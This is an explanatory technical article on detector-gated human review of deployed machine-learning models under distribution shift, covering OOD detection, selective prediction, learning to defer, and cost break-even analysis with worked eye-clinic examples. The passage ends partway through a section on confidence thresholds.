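# Detector-gated human review of deployed models under distribution shift

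## What detector-gated human review is

In detector-gated human review, a machine-learning model decides some cases and a person decides the rest. A function called a detector scores each incoming case for how unfamiliar or error-prone it is, and a rule called the gate compares that score with a threshold. The model's answer takes effect without human review unless the score passes the threshold, in which case a person decides. Content moderation on large online platforms works roughly this way. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes how an algorithm filters out the inappropriate posts that are easy to detect and human moderators screen the others.

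A gate is needed because an ordinary model returns an answer to every input, however strange. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can abstain, treats this as a basic drawback of learned models. It matters most under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a source that the training data did not represent. A model may handle such an input well or badly, and its output often looks the same either way.

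Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, make the case for the gate in medical imaging. A good model performs as expected on the vast majority of scans, and a hospital can usually read the few remaining ones by hand. Much of the safety problem would go away if some method could flag every scan outside the model's scope, but that is a big assumption.

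### One scan through the system

For example, *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a model built by a team at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The model reads optical coherence tomography scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina, and recommends one of four referrals: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only. It recommended the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 test patients. The team then collected scans of 116 more patients from another manufacturer's scanner, which they chose partly because its images differ so much from those of the first. To adapt the model to the new scanner, they retrained the stage that turns a raw scan into a map of tissues.

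A hospital that has just plugged in a new scanner may not have retrained anything. Suppose that such a hospital keeps the old model and puts a gate on it. (The gate and the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.)

A patient's scan from the new scanner is the model's input. The model outputs four probabilities, one for each referral, and the largest, 0.85, is for "observation only". The detector then computes a score. It could use the model's output, for instance by subtracting the largest probability from one, which here gives 0.15. Or it could measure how far the scan lies from the training scans in brightness and texture. If the hospital has chosen the second method with a threshold of 0.5 and the scan scores 0.7, the gate holds back the recommendation and a retina specialist decides. With the first method and the same threshold, the patient would have gone home under observation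 on the model's recommendation alone.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement with a classifier *m* and a confidence score *g*. The system outputs the prediction of *m* if *g*(*x*) is at least a threshold τ, and otherwise filters the case out. Confidence is the inverse of the detector's score, so a low *g* corresponds to a high score for unfamiliarity. The threshold is the easiest part for an operator to adjust. Raising it sends more scans to the specialist, including more that the model would have read correctly.

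A detector that is separate from the model can screen inputs for any existing model, and the reason for a flag is easy to trace. But Hendrickx and colleagues point out that such a detector typically catches only novel inputs, because it has no access to the model's predictions and so cannot exploit patterns in its mistakes. A detector that uses the model's output can also catch familiar but ambiguous cases, though it is only as good as the confidence measure it relies on. Engineers can also train a single model to do both prediction and rejection, which may perform better but takes more work to build.

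### Which shifts a detector can notice

The new scanner changes the images but not the criteria for urgent referral. This kind of shift, in which the inputs change but the labelling rule does not, is usually called covariate shift. It can also occur without new hardware. Lundström and Lindvall give the example of a software update to a computed tomography (CT) scanner, and a change in the patient population can have the same effect. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, tells departments to be "particularly vigilant" after introducing new scanners or image-processing software, because either can affect performance unexpectedly.

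A detector that receives only inputs can in principle detect covariate shift, which is a change in the inputs. Its flags are useful only if the model fails on the changed inputs, and imaging studies have found both failure and continued good performance. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection*, report that even state-of-the-art models for outlining tumours on CT scans produce confidently wrong outlines on OOD inputs. By contrast, *Validation of Deep Learning–Based Automatic Retinal Layer Segmentation Algorithms* describes two networks, trained on 25,728 cross-sectional images of the retina, that kept working well on images from a different device, although image intensities differed markedly between the two devices. A detector tuned to intensity would have flagged those images, and reviewers would have found little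 to correct.

A second kind of shift introduces classes that were not in the training data. Suppose a patient has a retinal disease that the training set did not include, and the right referral is not one of the model's four options. The model can only output one of those four, so any answer it gives is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and then receives an image of a meerkat or a house number. An input-only detector may flag a new class if it looks different from the training data. The house number should be easy to detect, but the meerkat is harder because it is a furry animal in a natural setting, and a rare disease that closely resembles a common one may be harder still.

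In the third kind of shift, which researchers call concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. Suppose the hospital revises its guidelines so that a condition it used to refer as routine now counts as urgent. The scans look the same as before. Lundström and Lindvall note that in some clinical drift, the inputs keep their distribution and only the right interpretation changes. A detector that receives only inputs cannot detect this change. It will flag the affected scans no more often than before, and the model will keep giving its old answer with the same confidence.

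To find concept shift, someone has to compare the model's answers with the truth. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular audits of AI output against a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and tracking how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. Such an audit examines past decisions across many patients. It can lead the hospital to withdraw or retrain the model, but it comes too late to divert the scans that revealed the problem.

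The boundaries of these categories are imprecise. Convention partly determines how much the images must change before a scan counts as shifted, and Jaeger and colleagues call the question of what makes an outlier "highly subjective" for covariate shifts. Any figure for how often shift occurs therefore depends on the threshold chosen.

### Three lines of research

Work on gates comes from three fields that grew up largely apart, each asking a different question about the case in hand.

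Selective prediction estimates whether the model is likely to be wrong. It began with machines that read printed characters on business documents such as cheques. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated character recognition as a problem of minimising expected loss, with rejection as one of the available decisions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. The 1970 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in full in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, already allowed for human review, since rejected characters went to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". Chow also noted that rejection catches some characters the machine would have read correctly. The optimal rejection rule is part of the theory of which cases to send to a human.

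OOD detection is meant to identify unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017. They tested the simplest detector available, which scores each input by the largest probability in the model's output. That probability is a poor guide if taken literally. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given random noise, it assigned an average probability of 91% to its chosen digit. But ranking inputs by confidence can work even when the confidence figures are badly inflated. Real digits tended to get higher probabilities than noise, and in about 90% of random pairings of a digit with a noise image, the digit scored higher.

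In the same experiments, Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper text and then gave it other kinds of writing. The detector's corresponding figure was 80% for words from tweets but 61% for words from blogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose. Guessing would give 50%. Mild shift is harder to detect than gross shift, which is a problem if deployed models mostly receive mild shift.

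Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems, though they used the same score for both. Later work on OOD detection often treated them as one problem. Jaeger and colleagues object that researchers in the field commonly say they want to catch a classifier's failures, then test whether their methods catch outliers. Failures and outliers overlap only partly. The retinal networks that coped with a new device produced good outputs from unfamiliar inputs, while an ambiguous scan from the old device may be entirely familiar and still lead to a wrong referral.

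In learning to defer, the decision to hand a case to a human depends on whether the human would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017; published 2018) introduced the idea for a system in which a model either predicts or outputs PASS, which sends the case to an outside decision-maker. Earlier methods applied a fixed penalty for every PASS during training. *Predict Responsibly* replaced that penalty with the human's loss on each case and proved that the two methods are equivalent if that loss is constant. If it varies, the best decision can reverse. In the paper's example, a model for detecting melanoma is unreliable on the non-pigmented form of the disease. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Training a rule that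 accounts for this requires a record of how people decide, and this first paper used simulated human decision-makers.

A gate in use receives difficult ordinary cases and shifted cases in the same queue. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) handles both by modeling the incoming stream as a mixture of cases from the training distribution and cases from another distribution. Treating the stream as a mixture is also the easiest way to count a gate's decisions.

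### Three policies and how to count their results

Suppose the eye clinic receives 1,000 scans, 900 from the old scanner and 100 from the new one. The model misreads 45 of the scans from the old scanner and 40 of those from the new one. The detector flags 45 scans from the old scanner, 10 of them misread, and 80 from the new one, 32 of them misread. The definitions that follow use these invented counts.

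| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shift frequency (*s*) | share of incoming cases that are shifted | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | share of shifted cases that the detector flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate (*f*) | share of ordinary cases that the detector flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| Coverage | share of cases on which the model acts without review | 875 of 1,000, or 87.5% |
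| Silent failure | a wrong model decision that the gate does not flag | 43 cases |
| Selective risk | error rate on the cases the model keeps | 43 of 875, or 4.9% |

Coverage can be calculated from the first three rates as 1 − *sd* − (1 − *s*)*f*. Selective risk cannot be calculated from those rates alone, because it also depends on whether the flagged cases are the ones the model gets wrong. Of the 80 detections here, 48 were scans that the model had read correctly, while 10 of the 45 "false alarms" prevented a real mistake. The clinic could raise *d* by flagging more scans from the new machine that the model reads well, but this would not help any patient. Only 8 of the 43 silent failures come from the new scanner. The other 35 are mistakes on ordinary scans, which a detector built to find unfamiliar images was unlikely to catch.

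The clinic can choose among three policies. It can run the ungated model, which acts on every scan without review, so coverage is 100%. It can run the gated model. Or it can have specialists decide every case, which reduces both coverage and silent failures to zero.

Even when humans review every case, some errors remain, because specialists make them too. When De Fauw and colleagues gave eight experts the same scans as the model and no other information, the best two chose the wrong referral for 6.7% and 6.8% of patients, and the other six did significantly worse than the model. Several improved when they could also see a retinal photograph and the clinical notes. A reviewer's value therefore depends on their skill and the information they have.

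Suppose the clinic's specialists are wrong on 8% of the scans they decide, flagged or not. In 1,000 cases, the ungated model makes 85 errors, and specialists reviewing every scan would make 80. The gated system makes 53, of which 43 are silent failures and 10 are the specialists' mistakes on the 125 scans they receive. Assuming a constant 8% somewhat overstates the gate's benefit, since scans that are hard for the model may well be hard for people too. On these figures, the gate avoids 32 errors compared with the ungated model but requires 125 specialist readings, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the price of a reading and the harm done by a wrong referral.

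## When a gated model costs less than an ungated one

In the eye clinic's count, the gate avoided 32 wrong referrals and used 125 specialist readings, or about four readings for each error avoided. The gate is worthwhile for the clinic if the harm from a wrong referral exceeds the cost of about four readings. The same reasoning gives two break-even points for any gate, the highest review cost and the lowest shift frequency at which it is still worthwhile.

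### The break-even review cost

Let *L* be the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review, in the same units. The model errs at rate *e*₀ on ordinary cases and *e*₁ on shifted ones, and the reviewer errs at rate *h* on both. We assume for now that, within each group, the detector flags the model's mistakes no more often than its correct answers.

Without a gate, the average cost per case is the error cost times the model's overall error rate:

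*L*[(1 − *s*)*e*₀ + *s* *e*₁]

Adding a gate changes nothing for unflagged cases, since the model still decides them. A flagged case now costs *c* for the review plus *Lh* for the reviewer's own mistakes. Flagged ordinary cases make up a share (1 − *s*)*f* of the stream, and on each of them review replaces an expected loss of *Le*₀ with *c* + *Lh*. Flagged shifted cases make up a share *sd*, and there review replaces a loss of *Le*₁. The saving per incoming case is therefore:

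(1 − *s*)*f*[*L*(*e*₀ − *h*) − *c*] + *sd*[*L*(*e*₁ − *h*) − *c*]

The first term is usually negative, because the reviewer is at best slightly better than the model on ordinary cases. When it is negative, gating costs less only if the second term more than offsets it.

Setting the saving to zero and solving for *c* gives the break-even review cost:

*c*\* = *L*(*e*_F − *h*)

Here *e*_F is the model's error rate on flagged cases, an average of *e*₀ and *e*₁ weighted by how many cases of each kind the detector flags. The gate lowers total cost when a review costs less than the error cost times the gap between the model's and the reviewer's error rates on flagged cases. In the clinic, the model misread 42 of the 125 flagged scans, or 33.6%, and the specialists misread 8%, a gap of 25.6 percentage points. The gate therefore lowers total cost as long as a reading costs less than 25.6% of the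 harm of a wrong referral.

This formula needs fewer assumptions than its derivation. If a clinic measures both error rates directly on flagged scans, it doesn't have to assume anything about which cases the detector picks or decide which scans count as shifted. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) point out in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that the costs in such models are hard to set because they often come in different physical units. But both break-even points depend only on the ratio of *c* to *L*, so the clinic doesn't have to price a wrong referral in pounds. It only has to decide how many readings it would do to prevent one.

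Two recent papers reach versions of the same rule. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) considers only accuracy. It proves that handing a fixed set of cases to a reviewer improves accuracy exactly when the reviewer is more accurate than the model on that set, and its river data support this. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) assigns separate costs to missed cases and false alarms, and divides the saving in error costs by the share of cases sent for review.

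### The break-even shift frequency

To find how much shift a gate needs, write *A* = *c* − *L*(*e*₀ − *h*) for the net loss on reviewing an ordinary case and *B* = *L*(*e*₁ − *h*) − *c* for the net gain on reviewing a shifted one. If both are positive, the gate pays once *sdB* exceeds (1 − *s*)*fA*, which happens when:

*s* > *fA* / (*fA* + *dB*)

If *B* is negative, review costs more than it saves even on shifted cases, and if *A* is also positive, no amount of shift makes the gate worthwhile. If *A* is negative and *B* is positive, review saves more than it costs on every kind of case, so the operator should review everything instead of using a gate.

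Full review costs *c* + *Lh* per case and differs from the gate only on the unflagged cases, so the same algebra applies with 1 − *f* and 1 − *d* in place of *f* and *d*. Full review is cheaper than the gate when *s* exceeds (1 − *f*)*A* / [(1 − *f*)*A* + (1 − *d*)*B*].

In this example with invented numbers, an error costs 100 and a review costs 5. The model errs on 5% of ordinary cases and 40% of shifted ones, and the reviewer errs on 3% of both. The detector flags 5% of ordinary cases and 70% of shifted ones. Reviewing an ordinary case has a net cost of *A* = 5 − 2 = 3, and reviewing a shifted case has a net saving of *B* = 37 − 5 = 32. The gated model costs less than the ungated one when the share of shifted cases exceeds 0.15 / (0.15 + 22.4), or 0.67%. Reviewing every case costs less than gating when that share exceeds 2.85 / (2.85 + 9.6), or about 23%. The table gives the cheapest policy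 at three review costs.

| Review cost | Ungated model cheapest | Gate cheapest | Full review cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.67% shift | 0.67% to 23% | above 23% |
| 20 | below 7% shift | 7% to 77% | above 77% |
| 40 | at any shift frequency | never | never |

If a review costs 40, *B* is negative, because reviewing a shifted case prevents only 37 units of expected loss. If a review costs less than 2, *A* is negative and full review is always cheapest.

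Past the break-even point, the saving from gating may still be small. When each review costs 5 and the shift frequency is 1%, the ungated model costs 5.35 per case and the gated one 5.27. If running the detector cost 0.08 per case, it would cancel that saving. At a shift frequency of 10%, the costs are 8.5 and 6.4, a saving of about a quarter.

Factories faced a similar choice long before machine learning, when deciding whether to inspect incoming parts. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a criterion under which they should inspect either all of the parts or none. In its simplest form, inspection saves money if the fraction of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of letting a defect through. The quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis found that manufacturers followed the criterion in the cases he analysed. But he noted that it depends on a critical assumption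 that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch made while the process is out of control reaches the inspection station, which is not true under distribution shift.

Deming's criterion has no middle option because it involves no detector. If the gate in the worked example picks cases at random, *d* equals *f*. With a review cost of 5, all three policies then cost the same at 8.6% shift, and at every other frequency either the ungated model or full review beats the gate. A gate is best at some frequencies only because the detector flags shifted cases at a higher rate than ordinary ones. Qian (2026) proves in *Removable Defects* that some detectors cannot do this at any threshold. A detector that works from a reduced view of each task, in which safe and dangerous tasks look the same, must let both through at the same rate. An input-only detector has this limitation under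 concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Flag precision and review load

Shift frequency also affects the precision of the flags and the review load. Precision, the share of flagged inputs that are truly shifted, is *sd* / [*sd* + (1 − *s*)*f*]. Review load, which is one minus coverage, is *f* + *s*(*d* − *f*). In the worked example, they change as follows:

| Shift frequency | Flags that are truly shifted | Review load | Break-even review cost |
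|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 5.7% | 6.3 |
| 5% | 42% | 8.3% | 17 |
| 10% | 61% | 11.5% | 23 |
| 50% | 93% | 37.5% | 35 |

Raising shift from 1% to 10% only doubles the number of reviews, because false alarms cause most of the reviews at 1%. The value of each review rises faster, because the model is wrong on about one in eleven flagged cases at 1% shift and about one in four at 10%.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how much precision can vary. Their detector flags sudden price moves in stock-index futures as signs of official economic announcements, and its flags can be checked against published calendars. On the Federal Reserve's meeting days, when every candidate was a real announcement, precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had a real announcement, it was 91%. On mid-month business days, when only 10.5% of candidates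 were real, it fell to 18.3%. Averaging the first two figures would have given an estimate of 95.5% for those mid-month days, while the precision formula, given the correct frequency, predicted 17.7%.

Huang and colleagues argue that detection and false-alarm rates, unlike precision, carry over from one setting to another, which is why the cost model uses *d* and *f*. Their counts only partly support this claim, since the detector caught 90% of the real events on the Fed's calendar but about two-thirds of those on the other two sets of dates.

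When shift is rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, compares a single detector with an ensemble whose false-alarm rate is 9.4 times higher. If 1% of images were synthetic, about 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, but only 13% of the ensemble's. In the worked example, cutting the false-alarm rate *f* from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision at 1% shift from 12% to 59%. If each review costs 5, it would also lower the break-even shift frequency from 0.67% to about 0.07%.

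False alarms add up when a case involves several decisions. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) calculate the oversight cost of an AI agent carrying out a business process. They add the extra cost of a human decision at every step where the gate stops the agent. The purchasing records they studied average about six events per case. If a gate raised false alarms independently on 5% of ordinary steps, it would interrupt about 26% of ordinary six-step cases at least once.

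### When a new shift gets past the detector

An operator has to estimate *d* from shifts already collected. Suppose the detector flags only 10% of a new kind of shift. If each review costs 5, the break-even shift frequency rises from 0.67% to about 4.5%, and the frequency above which full review is cheaper than the gate falls from 23% to 9%. Even between those frequencies, the gate saves at most 0.14 per case over the cheaper of full review and the ungated model.

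The drop would be hard to notice from the flags alone. The gate sends 5.5% of cases to review at 10% shift and 10% detection, and 5.7% at 1% shift and 70% detection. Few flags could therefore mean little shift or a lot of shift that the detector misses. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves more generally that no procedure can certify the current error rate from past labels and current unlabelled data without an assumption about how the missing labels behave. The operator has to audit some recent cases, including ones that the gate let through.

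A large fall in *d* is a realistic worry. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers that shared one architecture but differed in training. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in how well the detectors separated unfamiliar from ordinary images, more than any other factor. The pairing of detector and classifier explained another 21%, so retraining a model can change *d* even if the detector and the incoming cases stay the same.

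*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) offers one explanation. Many detectors measure whether a classifier is unsure which of its known labels to assign, not whether the input comes from another distribution. Such a detector misses an out-of-distribution input that the classifier confidently assigns to a familiar class.

*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a detector that raised no false alarms on validation data. On held-out data, it missed all 2,400 cases that needed intervention and fired on about 7% of ordinary ones. The detector triggered an automatic correction instead of a human review, but a review gate with the same rates would lose money however often shift occurs, as long as reviewing ordinary cases costs more than it saves.

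### Testing the assumptions

The derivation assumed that flags are independent of the model's errors within each group. Krumpl and colleagues tested this on ordinary images by measuring how often a detector ranks a misclassified image as more suspicious than a correctly classified one, which would be 50% of the time by chance. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from the network's intermediate layers, scored 50.03%, so the assumption holds almost exactly for it. A detector based on distance to the nearest training examples scored 63%, and the simple largest-probability score that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested reached 85%.

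When the assumption fails in this way, the gate does better than the cost model predicts. Suppose the detector's false alarms fall on ordinary cases where the deployed model errs 20% of the time instead of 5%. If a review costs 5, each of those false alarms saves 12, and the gate lowers total cost even if no shift ever occurs. The clinic's detector had the same advantage, since the model had misread 10 of the 45 ordinary scans that the detector flagged. Assuming independence would have put the break-even review cost at 19% of the error cost instead of 26%.

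The same experiment cannot answer the question for shifted cases, because its unfamiliar images belonged to classes the models had never learned, so there were no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones. Under milder shifts, models get some cases right and others wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports that a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the original photographs to 80%, 55% and 38% as the images became brighter. A detector that mostly flags the brightest images will pick cases with an error rate above the average for the shifted images, which helps the gate, while one that reacts to a harmless change in intensity will pick cases with a below-average error rate, which hurts it.

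Guérin and colleagues also stress that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss every error the model makes on familiar ones. How much this matters depends on how often shift occurs. In the worked example at 1% shift, familiar inputs account for about 93% of the model's errors, so a perfect detector would catch only the remaining 7%.

The assumption that reviewers are equally skilled on both groups is harder to defend, since people may find shifted cases hard too. If the reviewer errs on 20% of shifted cases instead of 3%, *B* falls from 32 to 15 and the break-even shift frequency roughly doubles, to 1.4%. At a 35% error rate, *B* is zero and the gate cannot reduce costs. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark of 15 datasets with simulated reviewers, savings disappeared once reviewers erred on 18% of cases, a threshold specific to the benchmark's cost settings. An operator would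 need to measure reviewers on flagged cases, since their everyday record mostly reflects ordinary ones. Fatigue and queues can also change *h* over a working day.

Error costs are rarely constant either. In their main scenario, Yu and colleagues set the cost of a miss at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a negative answer is then worth reviewing if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a positive answer only above 33%. A single average *L* would hide this difference. The break-even rule still holds if *L*(*e*_F − *h*) is replaced by the average loss that review prevents per flagged case, counting each error at its own cost. A gate that catches few errors can therefore still reduce the total cost if those errors are the costly ones.

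Changing the penalties for errors can also change how the ungated model behaves. When Singh and colleagues raised the penalty for a miss from 5 to 50, with false alarms fixed at 1, the break-even review cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35. That is about a fivefold increase, whereas the simple formula would give a tenfold one. Part of the gap probably arises because their ungated model adjusts its own threshold, accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. A gate should therefore have to beat a properly tuned ungated model.

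The saving also depends on having enough reviewers. Suppose the operator in the worked example handles 10,000 cases a day and has staff for 600 reviews. That covers the 565 flags expected at 1% shift, but at 10% shift the expected number rises to 1,150. If staff review a random 600 of those and the model's answers stand for the rest, the operator gets only about half of the saving. Shift can also arrive all at once, as with a new scanner, so staffing for the average frequency of shift may leave too few reviewers when the gate is most useful.

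When staff are limited, reviewing one case can mean not reviewing another that would have benefited more. Yu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review then adds no more than the one before. Audits make the shortage worse. Deng notes that they use the same analysts as ordinary review to check cases the model would otherwise have decided, and that they bring no benefit until the true outcome is known.

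*PairAudit* (2026) shows how much the choice of cases matters. It compares two ways of filling a fixed review budget on network-attack data containing an unfamiliar subtype of attack. In one test with 25,305 cases and 2,531 reviews, a baseline ranking corrected 225 errors on average, and the paper's method corrected 328. Dividing these figures by the number of reviews gives the break-even cost of a review, which rises from 8.9% of the cost of an error to 13% with no change in the model, the reviewers or the workload.

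### Very large losses

The comparison with an ungated model becomes less informative as losses grow. A gate that catches 70% of potentially disastrous cases is better than no gate, and its advantage grows with the size of the loss, but it still misses 30% of those cases. When the stakes are high, the more demanding comparison is with full review, or with not letting the model act at all.

Return to the worked example with reviews at 5 and 1% shift, keep the cost of an error on an ordinary case at 100, and let *L*₁ be the cost of an error on a shifted case. The gate remains cheaper than full review only if its miss rate, 1 − *d*, satisfies:

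1 − *d* < (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)*A* / (*s*[*L*₁(*e*₁ − *h*) − *c*])

If the loss *L*₁ is 1,000, the gated model costs less than full review as long as the detector misses fewer than 77% of shifted cases. The limit falls to 7.6% at 10,000 and 0.76% at 100,000. The example's detector misses 30%, so full review costs less once *L*₁ passes about 2,600.

Qian proves a general version of this result. In Qian's model, a specialised system either acts on a task or escalates it at a fixed cost, and acting on a task in the danger zone causes a loss of *L*. The tolerable miss rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*L*, so as *L* grows, any fixed miss rate above zero eventually makes the system worse than one that always escalates. The result uses only an upper limit on how often dangerous tasks occur, which helps in practice because past records are a poor guide to the frequency of very rare events.

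An operator can lower the miss rate by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also flags more ordinary cases. Suppose that with *L*₁ at 10,000, the operator reduces the miss rate to 7%, below the 7.6% limit, but raises the false-alarm rate to 40%. The extra reviews use up part of the gate's savings and lower the limit to 4.8%, so the gate now costs more than full review. A better detector lowers the miss rate without flagging more ordinary cases. Qian argues that running one need not be expensive, because in standard hypothesis testing the cost of a test grows only with the logarithm of the reduction in its miss rate.

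Showing that the miss rate is low enough takes more work. If a detector catches all *n* independent test cases, its miss rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 7.6% therefore takes about 40 examples of dangerous cases, and a limit of 0.76% takes about 400. Qian likewise finds that the number of labelled examples needed grows roughly in line with the loss. These examples are also scarce, since a system that successfully escalates dangerous cases produces few new disasters to learn from. The tests also cover only the kinds of danger that someone thought to include. The paper proposes escalating everything outside the categories its designers have declared and tested, which protects against unknown dangers but sends more harmless new cases to review.

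The alternative is to cap the loss, for example by limiting how much an automated agent can spend before anyone checks it. The case for a cap is stronger than the theorem implies, because the theorem assumes that escalation always resolves the problem at a fixed cost, and human reviewers make mistakes. In the worked example with *L*₁ at 100,000, a reviewer who errs on 3% of shifted cases leaves an expected loss of 30 per incoming case from those errors alone, six times the cost of a review. A better detector would not reduce that loss, but a cap limits the damage from both the reviewer's mistakes and the model's.

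## The theory of which cases to send to a human

The break-even rule for a gate is based on the average of the cases the gate flags. An operator who can estimate how likely the model is to err on each case can make the same comparison case by case and pay only for reviews that are worth their cost. The simplest version assumes a perfect reviewer and no shift. One line of theory extends it to unfamiliar inputs, and another to reviewers who make mistakes.

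### Chow's rule

If the reviewer is always right, keeping the model's answer on an input *x* costs *L* times the chance that the answer is wrong, and a review costs *c*. The operator should therefore review whenever:

1 − max *p*(*y* | *x*) > *c*/*L*

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the correct label, so the left side is the chance that the most likely label is wrong. Under this rule, known as Chow's rule, if an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, a person should review every case on which the model has more than a 5% chance of error. If the reviewer errs on 3% of all cases, the cutoff rises to 8%.

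*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to reject a case when the expected loss of the best available action exceeds the loss from rejecting. If all errors are equally bad, the right score is the chance of error, not entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. The two can rank cases differently. Suppose the eye clinic's model splits one scan 55% to 45% between two referrals, and gives another scan 60% for one referral and divides the rest evenly among the other three. The second scan has higher entropy, but the model is more likely to be wrong on the first.

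Many operators have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that limiting reviews and pricing them are equivalent problems under mild conditions, because every limit on the share of cases reviewed corresponds to some price. But using a price requires the model's probabilities to be accurate, while filling a fixed number of reviews requires only the right ranking of cases, which a model that is overconfident everywhere can still provide.

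### Adding unfamiliar inputs

A model can be 99% sure of its answer on an input that hardly ever occurs in its training distribution. Narasimhan and colleagues derive the best rule for a stream that mixes ordinary and OOD inputs. It uses the density ratio *g*(*x*) = *p*_out(*x*)/*p*_in(*x*), which is how many times more common an input like *x* is among OOD inputs than among ordinary ones. The rule rejects *x* when:

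(1 − *c*_in − *c*_out)(1 − max *p*_in(*y* | *x*)) + *c*_out *g*(*x*) > *c*_in

The constant *c*_in is the penalty for rejecting an ordinary input, *c*_out is the penalty for keeping an OOD input, and 1 − *c*_in − *c*_out is the penalty for an error on an ordinary input that the model keeps.

Suppose both constants are 0.1, the model is 99% confident, and the density ratio is 2. The left side is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.208, which exceeds 0.1, so the rule rejects the input. It would do so even if the model were 100% confident, because the density term alone is 0.2. If *c*_out is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule, which rejects only if the chance of error exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. Chow's rule would therefore keep this input, whose chance of error is 1%.

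This objective charges the same price for every OOD input the model keeps, whether or not the model would have got it right. That makes sense for new classes, where every answer is wrong, but not for a new scanner that the model handles fairly well. It also hides the shift frequency inside the constants. Both points become clearer in the notation of the cost model. Let *e*(*x*) be the model's chance of error on *x* if the case is ordinary and *e*₁ its chance of error if the case is shifted. With a perfect reviewer, review costs less than keeping the answer when:

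*e*(*x*) + [*s*/(1 − *s*)] (*e*₁ − *c*/*L*) *g*(*x*) > *c*/*L*

The weight on the density ratio grows with the shift frequency *s*. The table lists the density ratio above which a person should decide, assuming that the model is 99% confident on the input, an error carries a loss of 100, and a review carries a loss of 5.

| Shift frequency | Model always wrong on shifted inputs | Model wrong on 40% of them |
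|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2 | 11.3 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 1.03 |

A gate tuned when shift was rare will therefore leave too many unfamiliar inputs to the model once shift becomes common, even if the detector's scores are as good as before. If the model's error rate on shifted inputs is below *c*/*L*, the weight is negative, and unfamiliarity is not a reason to send an input to a human.

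*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) reaches a rule of the same form by requiring the gate to keep a minimum share of ordinary inputs. On a chart with the chance of error on one axis and the density ratio on the other, the best boundary between kept and rejected inputs is a sloping straight line. A detector that uses only one of these scores is limited to a vertical or horizontal line. This formulation does not need the shift frequency, which is usually unknown and often changes. An operator who wants the lowest total cost still needs it, because the right slope depends on that frequency.

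If the only aim is to separate unfamiliar inputs from ordinary ones, the density ratio alone is the best possible score. No other score has a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in hypothesis testing. But the ratio depends only on how common the inputs are, not on the model's errors or how serious they are.

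### Why a confidence threshold can fail completely

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that a threshold on the model's largest output probability (often called the maximum softmax probability) can perform arbitrarily badly when unseen classes appear, even if the model's probabilities are perfect for the classes it knows.

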